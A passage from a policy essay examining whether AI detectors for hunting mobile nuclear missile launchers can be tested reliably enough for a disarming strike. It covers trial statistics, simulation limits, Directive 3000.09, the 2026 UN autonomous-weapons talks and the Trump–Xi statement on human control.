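A detector that only just met the requirement would usually fail the test, because it would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,400 trials without a miss. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a detector could miss only about one launcher in 13,500, which is one twenty-eighth of the miss rate the strike itself allows.

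The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers hide ten launchers on each of 140 occasions, all in the same forest and under the same type of net. If the detector finds one of the ten, it will probably find the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 1,400 trials count as only about 255 independent trials, and they show that the miss rate is below about 1.2 per cent. At that rate, the chance of finding all 50 launchers is 55 per cent.

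To test the whole attack, not just the detector, to the same standard with live weapons, the attacker would have to fire 1,400 munitions at 1,400 vehicles, 28 times the number of launchers the country has. Testing each step separately costs less per trial but takes more trials. If finding, identifying, tracking and striking are equally reliable, each can fail only about once in 1,900 attempts for the whole attack to meet the standard, and showing this for one step takes about 5,700 trials without a failure.

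### A strike nobody can rehearse

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the detector will face in the war. Suppose 5 per cent of launchers hide in a way the trials never included, and the detector finds only half of those. Its recall would fall from 99.8 to 97.3 per cent (0.95 × 0.998 + 0.05 × 0.5), and the chance of finding all 50 launchers would fall from 90 to about 25 per cent. Another thousand trials with the hiding methods already tested would not reveal the problem.

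The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against opponents who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. Testers can meet that requirement for a weapon that fights tanks, because they can watch how armies hide tanks in wars. They have no comparable evidence for a weapon that targets nuclear launchers, because no nuclear state has ever had to hide its launchers from a disarming strike in progress.

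An attacker could test its detector in more realistic conditions by running it over the opponent's territory every day without attacking anything. It could then compare the alarms with the positions of launchers it had located in other ways, such as from radio traffic. The launchers and forests would be real, a big advantage over any exercise at home. But the comparison would leave out launchers that no other source had located, and those are probably the best hidden. It would also show only how the crews behave in peacetime.

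The opponent may save its best methods for a war. Air forces already do this with radar, leaving some settings, called war reserve modes, unused in peacetime so that nobody can record them and prepare a response. A missile brigade could do the same with a new kind of camouflage net or a set of hiding places that it never used in exercises.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that testing can narrow the range of conditions in which a model works well. If engineers train a model on many kinds of terrain but repeatedly test and adjust it in temperate Europe, it may get worse at recognising targets in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical terrain. They also warn that governments unsure how much AI weapons would matter may look for a conflict in which to test them. Even a war would be an imperfect test of a disarming strike. The closest precedents are the searches for non-nuclear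 missiles in Iraq and Iran, and neither produced a dependable count of the launchers destroyed.

### What simulation, red teams and monitoring can add

Simulation lets testers hide a million launchers under every kind of tree, in every season, at little cost. This is a good way to find weaknesses. If the detector misses launchers in simulated snow, for example, engineers know what to investigate.

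Simulation is much less useful as proof. A million simulated trials without a miss would put the miss rate below 0.0003 per cent, but only for launchers that hide as the simulator's designers expected. To show that the simulator predicts the real miss rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, testers would need roughly as many real trials as they would to test the detector directly.

How much a simulation can be trusted depends on what it simulates. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss AI inside nuclear-weapon systems, where real data are also scarce. Engineers can simulate the heat of a new missile's launch because they understand the physics of rocket combustion, but early-warning systems fail so rarely that there is little to base a simulation of their failures on. Simulating radar echoes from a launcher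 is more like simulating the missile's heat, since the physics is well known even if the details are difficult, while simulating a brigade commander's choice of hiding place is more like simulating an early-warning failure.

Hruby and Miller wrote that methods for testing and validating AI systems were at a very early stage, and that engineers often could not work out why a trained network gave a particular result. Armed forces accept a new missile after far fewer than 1,400 flights partly because engineers understand how it works and can calculate how it will behave in untested conditions, but nobody can do the same for a network with millions of weights.

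An attacker learns more from a red team's success than from its failure. If the team finds a cheap way to hide a launcher, the detector has a gap, but six months without finding one shows only that this team, with its own budget and ideas, did not find one. The opponent's missile brigades may still find a way, because they have had decades to think about the problem and they know their own terrain.

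Monitoring is most valuable for a system in daily use. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring that can identify changes in the surroundings, the incoming data and the way people use the weapon. If a detector that usually raises 150 alarms a day suddenly raises 60, its operators should find out whether a sensor has failed, the traffic has changed or the launchers have new nets. This could give a leader a reason to call off a strike, but never enough reason to order one, because monitoring does not count the launchers the detector misses.

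### Testing after every update

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. Retraining a detector on new images can change weights throughout the network, so a version that has learned to recognise launchers in snow may miss some that the old version found in summer. The 1,400 trials measure only the old version's performance. The Americans reportedly retrained some of Maven's algorithms overnight, which is faster than any programme of field trials could test the new versions.

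Engineers can run the new version on stored images from the old trials within minutes, which is a useful check that the detector still finds the launchers it found before. But if they adjust the detector until it passes, the stored images have in effect become training data, and a perfect score on them is then only weak evidence that the detector will find new launchers.

New trials do not entirely solve the problem, because a detector at the limit of acceptability still has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If engineers submit 20 such versions, each with its own set of trials, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). An agency can guard against this by recording every attempt, demanding more trials after each failure, and keeping test launchers hidden from the developers. Monthly updates with 1,400 trials each would require almost 17,000 trials a year.

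If engineers stop updating the detector instead, its test results still describe the version in use, but it becomes out of date as soon as the opponent changes its camouflage nets. Under Directive 3000.09, before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive also requires further tests after later changes, to ensure that they have not degraded "critical safety features". Those tests are easier than proving recall again, but a leader would not learn from them whether the new version still finds 99.8 per cent of launchers.

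### What a mistake costs

The evidence a user needs depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose acting on a false alarm costs *F* and ignoring a real launcher costs *M*. If the chance that a vehicle is a launcher is *p*, acting is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The cost ratios in the table are invented, and people would disagree about them, especially the last.

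| Use | Result of a false alarm | Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss | Lowest probability at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing an analyst | The analyst loses a minute | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Recommending a target | Staff plan a strike and may approve it | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Engaging without a human decision | The weapon destroys the wrong vehicle | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The original detector's alarms are right 32 per cent of the time on average. That is more than enough to cue an analyst, and may be enough to recommend a target if an officer really checks the recommendation, but it is far too low for a munition that acts alone. Requiring alarms from two independent detectors would raise precision to 99.8 per cent, but the pair would miss about five of the 50 launchers, which an attacker trying to limit damage might accept.

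In a disarming strike, a missed launcher could destroy a city, so *M* becomes enormous and the threshold falls. A commander who followed the formula would attack anything with even a small chance of being a launcher. At the looser setting, the commander would attack about 1,000 other vehicles, many with civilians in them, and the chance of having marked all 50 launchers would still be only about 61 per cent.

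Hruby and Miller also found that the risk depends on how AI is used. They considered AI tools that support decisions relatively low-risk, thought automatic retaliatory launch should be avoided altogether, and recommended a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology was better understood. Part of their reasoning is out of date, since machines now recognise objects and navigate without satellites better than they did in 2021.

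Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra scrutiny for any system that needs machine learning to work and contributes to decisions about lethal force. This would include systems that only give advice, whether or not a person approves the strike. The proposal makes sense for counterforce, because an error in a list of recommended targets could affect the whole strike, while an error in one munition affects one launcher.

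### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A munition sent after one launcher that an officer has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any launcher of a certain model in a valley is autonomous. A munition that searches two kilometres around a launcher's last known position is harder to classify because other vehicles may be in view.

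Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks, but an autonomous munition that hunts launchers would not be. It would also need a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or the countermeasures it was likely to face changed substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

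The directive mainly guards against attacks on the wrong target. It lists decoys, jamming and enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure, but defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. Reviewers also have to consider whether the weapon is effective, but the directive sets no minimum recall, so a weapon that missed one launcher in ten could pass if its mission was to limit damage. Nothing in the directive would stop a president from later using the same weapon to attempt a disarming strike.

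The policy also does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive's 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". Both versions instead call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre (2023) noted that changing this phrase would have been very significant because it had been central to the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

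The policy may be about to change or may already have changed. The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and suggests that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

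Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, adds that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in September, and it is unclear whether a revised directive is now in force.

The directive gives a large role to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic testing and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The military services run most of the trials themselves, so the cut did not end testing. But an office that small would struggle to check frequently updated software independently while also overseeing the Pentagon's other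 major weapons.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the command should reach its first level of operational readiness by 1 October 2027. The deadlines in the article cover guidance to the forces, career fields, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not standards for testing.

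### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, an expert group adopted a final report with elements for a possible agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026).

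Before the convention's review conference in November, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) gives their reasons, including unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports, and the talks ended on 21 November.

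Under the resulting compromise, the expert group has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, said governments would decide at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture (Yeni Şafak, *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed the agreement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

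A future treaty may not restrict counterforce. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, but a munition built to recognise missile launchers could fall outside that ban even though launchers have crews. The Red Cross also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. A launcher detector that has never faced wartime hiding methods seems likely to qualify, but governments would first have to agree on how much unpredictability is too much.

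### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. He added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

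VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the new agreement also covers conventional operations.

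According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the United States and China have not said what counts as a major military action or how either could check the other's compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike.

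A requirement for human approval could apply to the whole operation or to each target. A president would surely have to order a disarming strike, so the strike would meet the first requirement even if munitions then chose every target themselves. Requiring approval of each target would rule out such munitions, but compliance would be very difficult to verify, because a weapon that waits for an operator's approval may differ from one that does not by a few lines of software. Neither requirement would prevent a president from trusting a bad estimate of how many launchers the system had found.

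### Whether to wait

Some AI developers agree that the technology is not ready for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave poor reliability as a reason for refusing to let the Pentagon use the company's models in them. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. OpenAI then agreed to supply the Pentagon, on the condition that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human decision for each strike, so that condition may exclude very little.

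These companies know their own models well, but their statements are only indirect evidence about counterforce, because a munition that hunted launchers would probably use a small specialised detector instead of a general-purpose model. The lack of representative tests is a stronger reason to wait, since it affects both kinds of model.

Supporters of faster adoption reply that rivals will not wait. This argument is fairly strong for battlefield drones, because jamming can cut the link to the operator, and a drone that cannot choose a target may then be useless. It is much weaker for a disarming strike. If China built a weapon that could find American launchers or submarines, better hiding places and decoys would protect them, but an unreliable American weapon of the same kind would not.

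Another argument for going ahead is that people also make mistakes, sometimes worse ones. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter, although the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the climb and the airliner's civilian signal. On this view, a weapon only has to do better than the people it replaces, and testers can measure that with far fewer trials than they would need to show that it was perfect. If people mistook 15 per cent of civilian aircraft for hostile ones and a machine mistook 5 per cent, testing each on about 200 aircraft would usually be enough to show that the machine was better.

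The comparison is fair when somebody has to decide, for example whether to fire at an aircraft approaching a ship. But nobody has to launch a disarming strike, and analysts without the software could not search a whole country for launchers fast enough to attempt one. The alternative to an autonomous disarming strike is usually to wait, so the weapon has to be reliable enough to make striking safer.
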